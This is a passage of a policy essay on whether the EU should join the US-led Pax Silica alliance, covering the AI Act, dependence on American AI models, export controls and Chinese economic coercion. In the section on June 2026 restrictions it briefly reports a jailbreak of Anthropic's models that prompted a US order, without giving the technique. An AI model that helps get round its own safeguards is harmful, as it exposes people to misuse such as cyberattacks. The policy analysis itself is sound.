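In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause. American companies wanted changes too. In April 2026 AmCham EU, which represents American business in Europe, joined 14 other associations in urging lawmakers to agree quickly on an "ambitious" text, according to its *Industry calls for ambitious and simplified implementation of the AI Act* (2026).

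The US government may also have had some influence. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that EU officials had been discussing adjustments to the Act with the Trump administration. But the late standards and the demands from industry are better documented, and either could explain the delay on its own. Lawmakers used the same amendment to ban AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. They would be unlikely to have added a ban if their only aim had been to satisfy an American president who opposes regulation.

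### The objection, premise by premise

A full version of the European argument would run like this:

1. Washington wants its partners to regulate AI more lightly.
2. The San Francisco Declaration gives Washington new ways to press for this.
3. Under that pressure, the EU would give up some rules that it would otherwise have kept.
4. Therefore, by signing, the EU would lose some of its regulatory autonomy.

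Helberg's and Trump's statements are good evidence that Washington wants lighter rules, although it makes exceptions for its own security. In June, for example, The National reported that the US Commerce Department had made the developer Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals from two of its newest models. The administration objects mainly to rules that add costs for developers, as much of the AI Act does.

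It is harder to show that the declaration gives Washington new ways to press the EU, because Washington already had several. In December 2025, four days after the launch of Pax Silica, the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions in retaliation for EU digital rules, and named Mistral among the possible targets. The EU-US joint statement of August 2025 had already linked chip exports to EU policy. The EU planned to align its technology security requirements with American ones, and the United States would then try to make chip exports easier.

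Signing would add a regular meeting at which American officials could criticise European rules, and the governments most worried about chip supplies might listen. Startmag, citing Euractiv, reports that eastern member states in particular asked for supply guarantees before the EU joined in June. Many of them had been in the middle tier of the Biden administration's export rules.

The EU's record under pressure is mixed. In December 2025 the Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the EU's law on online platforms, despite months of American threats. Later that month Washington barred a former commissioner, Thierry Breton, and four other Europeans from entering the United States. The Commission withdrew neither the fine nor the law. Changing the AI Act would be slow and public, since Parliament and a majority of governments would have to agree. Enforcement is more vulnerable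 to pressure because officials can postpone an investigation or settle for a smaller fine, and outsiders may never learn whether a trade dispute influenced these decisions.

Earlier working groups give little reason to expect rapid convergence. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021, had ten. Its officials wrote a joint roadmap on measuring AI risks and agreed on definitions for 65 terms. The EU then passed the AI Act, while the United States passed nothing similar. *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, finds that transatlantic institutions support dialogue and joint research reasonably well but have not produced a formal, lasting AI partnership. The precedent is imperfect, because the Biden administration was sympathetic to AI regulation and did not want to talk the Europeans out of it.

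The argument is therefore weak on what European lawmakers may enact, but more convincing on enforcement, where the Commission has discretion and American pressure would be hard to detect.

### The Commission's reply and the American case

Before the EU joined in June, the Commission answered an earlier version of the objection by assuring the Council that nothing in Pax Silica "infringes on EU internal processes or decision-making", Agence Europe reported.

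The Commission's assurance fully answers the concern about a legal obligation, but it doesn't address pressure or convergence. It was also a European document that the United States did not sign, and the Commission gave it months before the San Francisco Declaration existed. A sentence in the Declaration recognising each participant's right to regulate AI would have been a stronger assurance, because the United States would have had to accept it.

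American officials would add that Europe has less to fear from lighter rules than it thinks. Helberg told the June summit that innovation and investment were among the surest ways to "broad-based prosperity". The practical argument is that a large developer can pay lawyers and testers in every market, while the cost may lead a start-up in Tallinn to avoid regulated products altogether, leaving hospitals and factories with fewer to choose from. Bean also argues that without complementary policies among like-minded countries, many could fall behind or turn to less secure AI.

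The Commission accepted part of the argument about cost when it proposed the Digital Omnibus. But regulation is only one influence on adoption. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, about 42% of Danish businesses with ten or more employees used AI, compared with about 5% of Romanian ones, though the same AI Act applies in both countries. Skills, money and the mix of industries must account for much of the gap. The figures can't show what the Act's high-risk duties will cost, because those duties had not yet started when the survey was taken.

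### A safety test done in America

Suppose the EU signs, and the working group on pro-innovation policy then recommends that participants accept one another's AI safety tests so that companies don't have to repeat them in each market. If the EU wants to cooperate, how far existing law allows it to do so depends on what "accept" means.

The AI Act requires the developer of a large language model with systemic risk to evaluate it, but not to do so in Europe. An American developer could therefore already send the results of tests done in the United States to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office could treat good results as strong evidence and ask for fewer extra tests, but it would have to keep its power to demand more information or evaluate the model itself.

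Once the high-risk duties start, a Texas company that sells a program for ranking job applicants could similarly put an American laboratory's results in its technical documentation, because providers of such programs normally carry out the conformity assessment themselves. If the laboratory had measured only accuracy, the company would still need to examine its data for bias.

Some face recognition systems may need a check by an independent body. Article 39 of the Act allows a body in a non-EU country to do this check if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The San Francisco Declaration would not be enough, because it isn't binding. The EU could negotiate a binding agreement without amending the Act. The EU and the US already have a mutual recognition agreement from 1998 for products such as telecoms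 equipment, under which American laboratories can test goods against European rules.

The EU could not automatically treat a pass under American rules as a pass under its own. If the American test didn't cover bias or human oversight, accepting it would remove duties that the AI Act imposes, and only Parliament and the Council can do that. A Commission official in the working group would then have to reject the test or propose new legislation.

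The group could also avoid the question of recognition by writing a joint testing protocol. If Europe's standards bodies adopted the protocol and the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that followed it would be presumed to have met the duties it covered. The text of the AI Act would stay the same, but American officials would have helped decide how much testing is enough. European officials would have had the same influence over the tests American companies use. The Commission could still withhold the reference if it found the protocol too weak, though it would be rejecting a text its own officials had helped write.

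## Technological sovereignty and dependence on American AI

Even if the EU keeps full control of its AI law, it may have little control over whether Europeans can use the AI that the law covers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. Supporters and opponents of joining Pax Silica can both cite the order, partly because they mean different things by technological sovereignty.

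### Owning, switching and having leverage

People use the phrase "technological sovereignty" for at least three aims, and a policy that serves one may do nothing for the others.

The most ambitious aim is ownership, where European companies design, make and run the technology themselves. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of thinking about AI power. By that standard, the paper notes, only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China can be sovereign, and every other country depends on one or both. *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* (Alemanno, 2026) argues that self-sufficiency is neither feasible nor desirable for any bloc, because none could reproduce the whole supply chain, from minerals to AI models.

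A more modest aim is to be able to switch providers. A hospital that can move its records from one cloud provider to another within a week is fairly safe if its provider raises prices or goes bankrupt, even if both providers are foreign. But if both are American, switching gives it no protection against a US government order to stop serving foreigners.

Leverage means holding something the supplier needs. The usual European example is ASML's lithography machines. A country with leverage may own little else and have no other supplier, but its supplier has a reason to hesitate before cutting it off.

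Alemanno, a professor of EU law at HEC Paris, defines digital sovereignty as the capacity to choose one's dependencies, shape their terms and act with partners when someone threatens those terms. Sovereignty in this sense combines the ability to switch suppliers with bargaining power, and is a more realistic goal for Europe than owning the technology it uses.

### The June 2026 restrictions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use AI to find and fix flaws in their software.

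The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The department can send one without first publishing a general rule. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give access to the models to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. Mayer Brown calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and to access to them.

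Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models kept working.

| Dates in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Some approved US organisations |
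| From 1 July | Users worldwide | US organisations first, with wider access under discussion |

The dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written on the day of the order, that the technique revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the risk. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman cite experts in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) who believe that Mythos models in the wrong hands could greatly speed up sophisticated cyberattacks, especially on banks.

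The order came three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*, described Western allies as unsettled by a possible American "kill switch", the power to shut off technology that other countries rely on. Newsday (2026) reported that French President Emmanuel Macron made what he called a forceful plea for the United States not to keep cutting-edge AI to itself. He also warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access like a light. According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), he led talks on releasing the most advanced models through "trusted partners" and met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

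Both models were still unavailable in Europe when the Commission confirmed on 25 June that the EU had joined Pax Silica. At the summit in Washington that day, Helberg defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing advanced models, saying it protected friends and partners from attack, The National reported. A State Department representative added that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible, and that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding".

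Washington was cautious about OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. On 26 June OpenAI announced that it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and would first offer the model to a small group of vetted partners.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Fable and Mythos on 30 June. According to Thomas and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. But the department "reserves the right" to reconsider, and may require a licence again if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "should circumstances change". The second condition sets almost no limit on the department, and foreign governments have no formal role in the decision.

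Even other parts of the US government may have little say. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a congressional committee that the June order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### The case against joining

France has reportedly charged that Pax Silica would "colonise" Europe. The word is an exaggeration if taken literally, because the EU joined voluntarily and may leave, but it is more reasonable as a description of the economics. A classic colony sold materials and bought finished goods on terms set by others. Europe sells machines and components to the AI industry and buys back the most valuable products, models and cloud services, under American export law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, similarly called Europe a "digital colony between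 two AI empires" in Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), though he proposed a smarter strategy of cooperation rather than isolation.

Macron wanted American models for Europe at the G7, although his government had been the main obstacle to joining Pax Silica in March. These positions can be consistent, because a government can sensibly want to buy American models and still refuse to join an alliance that the United States leads. France also has a commercial interest in European independence, since the French developer Mistral would gain customers if European governments bought fewer American models.

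Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at the University of Cambridge, points out that a supplier can revoke access to a model at once, and that the customer cannot stockpile it. Customers usually reach a leading American model over the internet, and it runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. By contrast, European countries store gas for the winter, a chip maker can keep several months' worth of gallium in a warehouse, and a processor bought last year will go on working if Washington bans new sales. A bank in Milan that was using Fable to check its software on the evening of 12 June would have had nothing in reserve.

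Models with published weights, the numbers that training produces, are an important exception because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines. Mistral has released such models for years. A bank could keep one as a backup, but it would probably be weaker than the best American models, which the bank could not download. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point therefore applies most to organisations that need the best model, such as those defending networks against attackers who also have good AI.

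Opponents of joining can also quote Helberg, the American official who designed the alliance. His essay of 23 June, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, presents Pax Silica as an alternative to digital sovereignty as most governments understand it. He aimed the essay at the United Nations, which he accuses of encouraging every country to build its own computers, data and models. He argues that dozens of governments would spend billions copying the same products for markets too small to support them, and that by the time they finished, American firms would have moved on to something new.

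Helberg prefers what he calls "innovation sovereignty", the ability to create things that don't exist yet. Countries that trust one another would each contribute their strengths, such as computing power, minerals, talent or capital, and use the best technology available among them. Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies* describes the essay as a message also meant for Europe and a blueprint for how Washington wants to organise its allies' technology.

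His argument about waste is good, because twenty-seven national chatbots would be a poor use of European money. But he assumes that trusted partners will keep supplying one another, even though Washington had cut them all off 11 days before he published the essay.

His main historical example has the same problem. When mobile networks moved to 5G, the United States had no large maker of the radio equipment, so American companies bought it from trusted allies and concentrated on cloud services and software. They could do this safely because they could switch between Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea, and they had leverage because the equipment stood on American soil. Even so, Washington's confidence in allied suppliers had limits. In February 2020, Attorney General William Barr suggested that the United States should consider acquiring a controlling stake in Nokia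 or Ericsson.

### Europe's chips, computing power and models

The case for joining begins with Europe's weak position. The EU lacks the chips, infrastructure and homegrown models to compete on equal terms with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *US vs China* (2026). Alemanno writes that American providers hold around 70% of the European cloud market and European providers hold 15%.

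Mistral shows how far Europe is behind in computing power. It trained the preview version of its Mistral Large 4 model on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell processors at its European data centres, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026). Each is very roughly two and a half times as fast as Nvidia's older H100 in the arithmetic common in training, so the cluster is equivalent to fewer than 10,000 H100s, about a tenth of what xAI had in Memphis in January 2025. Mistral also relied on American chips to train the model, even though the company and its data centres are European.

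The EU's main response is the AI gigafactory, a very large data centre for training and running advanced models. EuroHPC, the European body that buys and runs supercomputers, opened a call on 30 July for groups of companies and public bodies to build up to seven. It expects to choose the groups in early 2027, and operations are due to start within 18 months, by the second half of 2028. The Commission expects up to €10 billion of EU and national money to attract at least €20 billion of private investment.

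If the full €30 billion materialises and all seven gigafactories go ahead, each will have about €4.3 billion on average. When the Commission announced the idea in February 2025, it described a gigafactory as having about 100,000 advanced AI chips. Nvidia's chief executive said in 2024 that a Blackwell processor would cost $30,000 to $40,000. At that price, the chips alone would cost $3 billion to $4 billion, leaving little for buildings and power. Most of the money would go to American chip designers, since no European company sells a comparable processor in large numbers.

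Gigafactories would still reduce one kind of dependence. If Washington stopped selling new chips, European researchers could keep using installed chips to run downloadable models, including Mistral's. They would have time to adjust, unlike the customers who lost access to Fable within hours. But a gigafactory wouldn't give Europe access to a leading American model if its developer refused to provide it.

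The Commission's technological sovereignty package addresses dependence more directly. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would grade the sovereignty and security of cloud and AI systems on four levels. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* says the aim is to ensure that no supplier can shut down sensitive public-sector computing. The Commission hopes for political agreement on the act in the last quarter of 2027. Uren (2026), in *Europe Wants to Wean Itself Off U.S. Tech*, supports the package but doubts it will have a major impact in the short term.

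Europe will depend heavily on American AI until at least 2028, whatever it decides about Pax Silica. Supporters of joining conclude that Europe should spend those years inside the group that discusses the supply chain.

### Mutual dependence as protection

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has called for an AI alliance between the United States and Europe. The best strategic argument for one comes from Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, who argues that mutual dependence makes it more damaging for Washington to cut Europe off. If American data centres rely on European equipment and American developers earn much of their income from European customers, stopping the trade also hurts American companies.

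Thomas and colleagues reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had confidentially filed to go public. Investors will pay less for a company that could suddenly lose its foreign customers. Macron's warning at the G7 relied on the same reasoning.

Europe also has more to bargain with than ASML. Alemanno cites a February 2026 study by the Jacques Delors Institute, a think tank, which identifies 67 products for which the EU supplies more than 80% of US imports. This figure may overstate US dependence, because the United States may make plenty of some of these products at home or manage without them. The Commission has also approved €319 million of state aid for a factory in Austria where Infineon will make gallium nitride power chips, which control electricity efficiently and are useful in data centre power supplies.

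But the June episode exposes a weakness in Leicht's argument, because the prospect of harm deters officials only if they consider it. The State Department runs Pax Silica and hears the allies' complaints, but the Commerce Department wrote the letter. Without an interagency review, nobody had to ask the diplomats how the letter would affect the alliance.

The US government can stop access to a model in an evening. Europe has real leverage, but it would also work too slowly to restore a service that a hospital needed the next morning. If the Dutch government retaliated by refusing licences for new ASML machines, chip factories would keep using the machines they had, and American developers might not notice a shortage of processors for a year or more. Most of those factories are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the retaliation would hit those countries before the United States.

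The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, as supporters might point out, but nothing in the documented reasons for lifting them suggests that European pressure was responsible. Lutnick referred to Anthropic's security commitments. The order is also an imperfect test of Leicht's theory. The government was worried about a jailbreak and had no dispute with Europe, so officials may not have considered how allies could respond. Mutual dependence might work better against a deliberate threat, when both sides would have time to consider the consequences.

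### What the November text offers on access

The San Francisco Declaration does not promise Europe secure access to anything. Its clause on mutually beneficial access specifies no product, quantity or minimum supply period.

The founding declaration's promise to "endeavor" to provide access was slightly stronger, but it gave signatories little protection from the June order. Britain, Japan and South Korea had signed in December 2025, and their citizens lost both models at the same time as everyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute had even helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

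The San Francisco Declaration offers more support for Washington restricting an AI model than for its partners keeping it. Suppose the Commerce Department sent a similar letter today, and a signatory such as Japan complained that it breached the declaration. A leading AI model fits the declaration's description of sensitive technologies because it is software on which the AI economy depends. A jailbreak could give a hostile government the model's abilities, which is close to the harm that the signatories describe. They also called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect such technologies, and an export licence is such a policy. Japan could cite only the phrase about mutually beneficial access, and American officials could reply that nobody benefits if the technology leaks.

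A country that needs American chips may still benefit from the declaration through regular contact with the officials who decide on exports. A Commission representative taking part in the discussions could also ask for better terms.

The most useful request would be for advance warning. Alemanno recommends that Europe and its partners develop joint safeguards against politically motivated disruptions of service. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article republished by Ya Libnan, reports a related request made after the June order by Omran Sharaf, the UAE's assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology. He wanted trusted partners to take part in the process and apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". The UAE has signed the new declaration, so its officials could raise this in the working group on technology security and resilience.

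A workable clause might commit each signatory to consult the others before restricting a model that they use, and to keep it running for hospitals, banks and power companies for 30 days. It would need an exception for an attack in progress. US officials would probably object to any fixed period, because in June they wanted the models withdrawn immediately. Even as a non-binding promise, the clause would be more useful to Europeans than a general statement about access.

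### Whether refusing to sign reduces dependence

By 12 June, Sweden and Finland had signed the founding declaration, but France and Germany had not. People in all four countries lost access to Fable that evening, whether or not their government had signed.

Refusing to sign the San Francisco Declaration would not change Europe's cloud contracts, chips or models, and American providers would still have about 70% of the cloud market. The United States can also use its technology against people who have no connection with any alliance. Alemanno points out that judges and prosecutors at the International Criminal Court in The Hague have lost bank cards and digital accounts under American sanctions. The court is replacing Microsoft Office with a European open-source suite, which is possible because good alternatives exist for office software.

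Signing could still make it harder to reduce dependence later. If the highest levels of the Commission's cloud framework exclude American providers from sensitive government work, Washington could complain that Europe was discriminating against an "aligned partner" and denying American companies fair conditions for innovation. The Commission could reply that the signatories also want to reduce excessive dependencies, and that the text does not exempt dependence on the United States. But the argument would take place in an American-led forum, among governments that want American chips.

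The Commission has tried to keep cooperation and regulation separate. In early July its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the EU wanted to intensify talks with Anthropic about Mythos and in the meantime had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. He added that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The OpenAI model was a useful substitute, but OpenAI is also American, and the GPT-5.6 delay had just shown that Washington could influence its releases too.

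Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence" as a practical alternative to self-sufficiency. A government would map its dependencies at each layer, start with the risks it can realistically reduce, find additional suppliers, and write its contracts and technical standards so that it can switch between them. The EU could do this whether or not it was a signatory. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, told Axios that governments were already reaching this conclusion and would join Pax Silica and work with American technology where possible, and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit if governments looked beyond American suppliers.

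A European tax office that uses an American model to detect fraud could reduce its dependence by keeping a downloadable model ready on a computer in Europe and testing it every few months. The backup would cost money and might detect less fraud, but the office could start using it within hours of another letter from the Commerce Department, without waiting for a gigafactory or a decision by the Council.

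## Economic coercion and Europe's ties with China

Europe depends on the United States for its best AI models and on China for many of the minerals in the machines that run them. In October 2026, Euronews described Europe as scrambling to reduce its dependence on both countries. The San Francisco signatories were thinking mainly of China. Guancha reported that they agreed to strengthen cooperation against economic coercion, supply disruption, and non-market policies and practices.

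### Goods withheld and goods sold too cheaply

China's treatment of Lithuania is a clear European example of economic coercion. In November 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office in Vilnius with "Taiwanese" in its name, although most countries require "Taipei" instead. Within weeks Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods. Companies elsewhere in the EU also reported trouble with products that contained Lithuanian parts.

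Non-market policies and practices are state support or pressure that gives companies an advantage they could not have won by competing. Examples include cheap loans from state banks, subsidies for unneeded factories, and rules that make foreign investors hand over their technology.

The second problem can lead to the first. A plant in Stade, Germany, stopped producing gallium in 2016, after Chinese output pushed the price down. European buyers were paying less, so few complained. In 2023 China began to require export licences for gallium, and by then Europe had almost no producers of its own.

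Neither Pax Silica declaration names China, and the wording of the first may have been toned down. The version NE Global printed refers to "coercive dependencies" and "state-backed overcapacity". The copy published by the Lithuanian government omits "state-backed", and the version that governments signed has "excessive" instead of "coercive".

Helberg has been less careful in person, saying at the Hudson Institute that America's opponents were using AI supply chains "as tools of political coercion" and dependency "as a leash".

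### The EU's own law on coercion

The EU has had a law against economic coercion since December 2023, the Anti-Coercion Instrument (Regulation 2023/2675). Under the law, a non-EU country engages in economic coercion when it applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. Officials must also consider how severe the measure is, whether it fits a pattern, and whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern.

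The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. The Council then has about eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists, so one government can't block the decision. If the Council finds coercion, the Commission asks the other country to stop and tries to negotiate. The EU can retaliate only if that fails. Its options include tariffs, export restrictions, and limits on investment and public contracts.

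The definition applies to any country outside the EU, including the United States. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries, six of them EU members, with tariffs for opposing his plan to acquire Greenland, which fits the definition almost exactly. Macron called for the EU to use the instrument, which it had never done, but Trump withdrew the threat within days. The US Trade Representative's threats in December 2025 over European digital rules would probably qualify too. The order that cut Europeans off from Anthropic's models in June 2026 would not, because Washington wasn't trying to get Europe to do anything.

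In its draft of the San Francisco Declaration, the United States asked members to coordinate their responses to economic coercion, according to Freitas de Sousa (2026) in *União Europeia com reservas em relação à Pax Silica* (roughly "European Union has reservations about Pax Silica"), an article in the Portuguese newspaper Jornal Económico. The signatories have not agreed on what a joint response would be or who would decide whether coercion had taken place. A group convened by the United States is unlikely to find that the United States itself has used coercion.

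The European law also limits what individual member states could contribute. Trade policy belongs to the EU, so even if Germany had signed, it could not impose tariffs on Chinese goods at its partners' request. The Commission and the Council would have to go through the procedure above. But the same law requires the Commission to consult other countries that face similar coercion, so the EU can already coordinate with Japan or Australia without signing anything in San Francisco.

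### Minerals and markets

Estimates of Europe's dependence on Chinese minerals vary a good deal with what is counted. Most of these estimates come from the Commission and Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, but the gallium figure comes from the US Geological Survey.

| Material | China's share |
|---|---|
| Heavy rare earths, for magnets that must withstand heat | About 100% of EU supply |
| Finished rare-earth magnets | About 98% of EU supply |
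| Magnesium, for aluminium alloys | About 97% of EU supply |
| Light rare earths | About 85% of EU supply |
| Rare-earth metals and compounds of all kinds | About 46% of EU imports by weight in 2024 |
| Newly refined gallium | About 98% of world output |

The 46% is less reassuring than it looks, because it measures materials that still need processing and Russia supplied more than a quarter of the total. European car and robot makers mostly buy finished magnets, so the 98% is a better guide to what an embargo would do. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act sets a 2030 target of getting no more than 65% of the bloc's yearly consumption of any strategic raw material from one outside country, and Europe is a long way from that level for magnets. A factory that opened in Narva, Estonia, in 2025 can make about 2,000 tonnes of magnets a year in its first phase, very roughly a tenth of what Europe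 uses.

Chinese export controls disrupted European industry within about two months in 2025. In April, in response to American tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them, and the rule applied to buyers everywhere. By early June CLEPA, which represents European makers of car parts, reported that several production lines had stopped and that the Chinese authorities had granted only about a quarter of the licences its members had requested. Stockpiles of magnets would have helped more than the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which would have been little use because China wasn't demanding a European decision.

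The EU exported about €213 billion of goods to China in 2024, roughly 8% of its total goods exports, and imported about €518 billion. Its exports to the United States were two and a half times as large as those to China. On these figures, China has more sales to lose than Europe in a general trade war, but it can still do a lot of damage by withholding one component.

The exposure is also uneven. Germany accounts for over two-fifths of EU exports to China. ASML made more than a third of its 2024 sales there. Volkswagen delivered nearly a third of its cars to Chinese customers that year, but it builds most of those cars in China, so they hardly appear in the export figures. The Brussels think tank CERRE found in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) that member states take different positions on China and that the EU has no clear, unified one. The uneven exposure helps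 explain these differences.

### How the Nexperia dispute stopped chip deliveries

Nexperia is a chip maker based in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that often cost a few cents each. A modern car contains hundreds of them. Nexperia makes many of its chips in Hamburg, on silicon discs called wafers, but it sent about 70% of its European output to a factory in Dongguan, China, which cut up the wafers and packaged and tested the chips.

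Wingtech had been on an American export blacklist since December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a blacklisted firm, which brought in Wingtech's subsidiary Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to give himself a veto over major decisions at Nexperia. Within days a Dutch court suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and it later placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

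On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips. Car makers had small stocks, and many had designed Nexperia's parts into their circuits. They could find other suppliers, but testing and approving a replacement part usually takes months. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico before the end of the month, and Volkswagen warned that it might have to do the same in Germany.

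US talks with China eased the dispute. After Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October, the White House announced that shipments would resume. China began granting exemptions for civilian use, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for a year. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. But the company's Dutch and Chinese operations remained in conflict. The Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and in February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation into how Nexperia had been run.

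People disagree about why the Dutch acted. Karremans said he had evidence that Zhang was moving know-how and production out of Europe, and denied acting at American request. Court papers showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Zhang would probably have to go if Nexperia wanted an exemption from American restrictions, though this does not rule out Karremans's account.

China's export ban arguably meets the European definition of coercion, since it pressured a member state to reverse a particular act. China would reply that it had a legitimate concern because the Dutch had taken control of a Chinese company. The EU never had to settle the point, because China granted exemptions about five weeks after the ban. The Commission's examination alone could have taken three times as long.

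The case is awkward for both sides of the San Francisco dispute. It supports the American argument for finding second suppliers, because one packaging factory in China was enough to stop assembly lines on other continents. It also supports the European fear of being caught between the United States and China. The chips were far from advanced AI technology, so officials drawing up a list of sensitive technologies would very likely have left them out.

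### China's response

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to the declaration on 16 November without making any threat. The spokesperson called AI the common property of all humanity and said that nobody should draw ideological lines in the field or form closed, exclusive groups, Guancha reported.

State media were harsher. On 25 November Science and Technology Daily accused the ten governments of "politicizing and blockading" the AI supply chain, and argued that excluding China would raise costs, slow innovation and deprive their companies of a market. A longer commentary in the same paper a day earlier cited a June Associated Press report that American export controls had helped Chinese chip makers grow and weakened Nvidia's position in China.

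The commentaries are partly right about cost, because a second source of gallium will usually be more expensive than the Chinese one. Nvidia's example is also relevant to any European company whose government is considering tighter controls. But the declaration bans no exports to China, so the blockade that the commentaries criticize doesn't exist. They also leave out China's own restrictions.

Those restrictions may soon cover AI. On 16 October, a month before the San Francisco signing, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The draft exempts technology that is already public and doesn't cover access through websites or apps. A European company could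 therefore keep using a Chinese model it had already downloaded, but it might need a licence to have a Chinese developer install a restricted model in a Frankfurt data centre. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

China is also offering its own grouping, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025 as an international body for AI development and governance, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. According to EconoTimes, the Commission said the EU had received no formal invitation to join as of 23 October 2026. Europe has therefore not had to choose between WAICO and Pax Silica. The *Science and Technology Daily* commentary of 24 November quotes a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a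 Washington think tank, which found that many middle powers are avoiding the choice by "joining everything".

### Protection or provocation

None of the objections Euronews reported in November was about Chinese retaliation. Freitas de Sousa mentions two worries, both about the United States: that Washington has restricted its partners' access to advanced AI before, and that Trump wants American technology companies to have more freedom than the EU would accept. The article also names the French and Dutch governments as critics, but the views it reports from them date from the dispute over the founding declaration.

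The worry about China comes from commentators. Guancha argues that European companies will have to weigh the commercial cost if Washington later pushes its allies to restrict trade with China more widely. European governments may well share this worry without saying so, since diplomats have good reason not to advertise a fear of retaliation, but there is no direct evidence that such concerns delayed the EU's signature.

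Cooperation still poses a dilemma. It lets countries share stocks, pay for new refineries and make an embargo less damaging, but it can also give China a reason to impose one.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an embargo on magnets would cost Europe €20 billion and has a 10% chance of happening in any year, giving an expected loss of €2 billion a year. If joint action cut the damage to €8 billion but made an embargo more likely, Europe would still be better off as long as the chance stayed below 25%. But a refinery takes years to build, while joint action could anger China immediately. Until the refinery opens, an embargo would still cost the full €20 billion, so any increase in the risk would leave Europe worse off.

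Japan's experience is the best evidence that cooperation works. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped for about two months in 2010, during a dispute over a fishing boat captain. Japan then helped finance the Australian mining company Lynas, and over the next decade or so China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from around 90% to around 60%. Both Japan and Australia signed in San Francisco. Japan's new suppliers made it less vulnerable, but China still announced new limits on exports of dual-use goods to Japan in January 2026, during a quarrel over Taiwan.

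There is also good evidence that China retaliates when provoked. After the EU put extra duties on Chinese electric cars in 2024, China imposed duties on European brandy and pork. It was responding to a costly measure, and a non-binding declaration costs China nothing directly. But China also punished Lithuania over the name of Taiwan's representative office there. Taiwan was not among the signatories in San Francisco, which makes a similar reaction less likely.

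This suggests starting with the measures least likely to provoke China. China has little reason to punish Europe for building a stockpile or a magnet factory in Estonia, and either would make a later confrontation less damaging to Europe. New export controls or a ban on Chinese suppliers are much more likely to bring retaliation, and the working groups have not yet proposed either.

### Trump in Shenzhen

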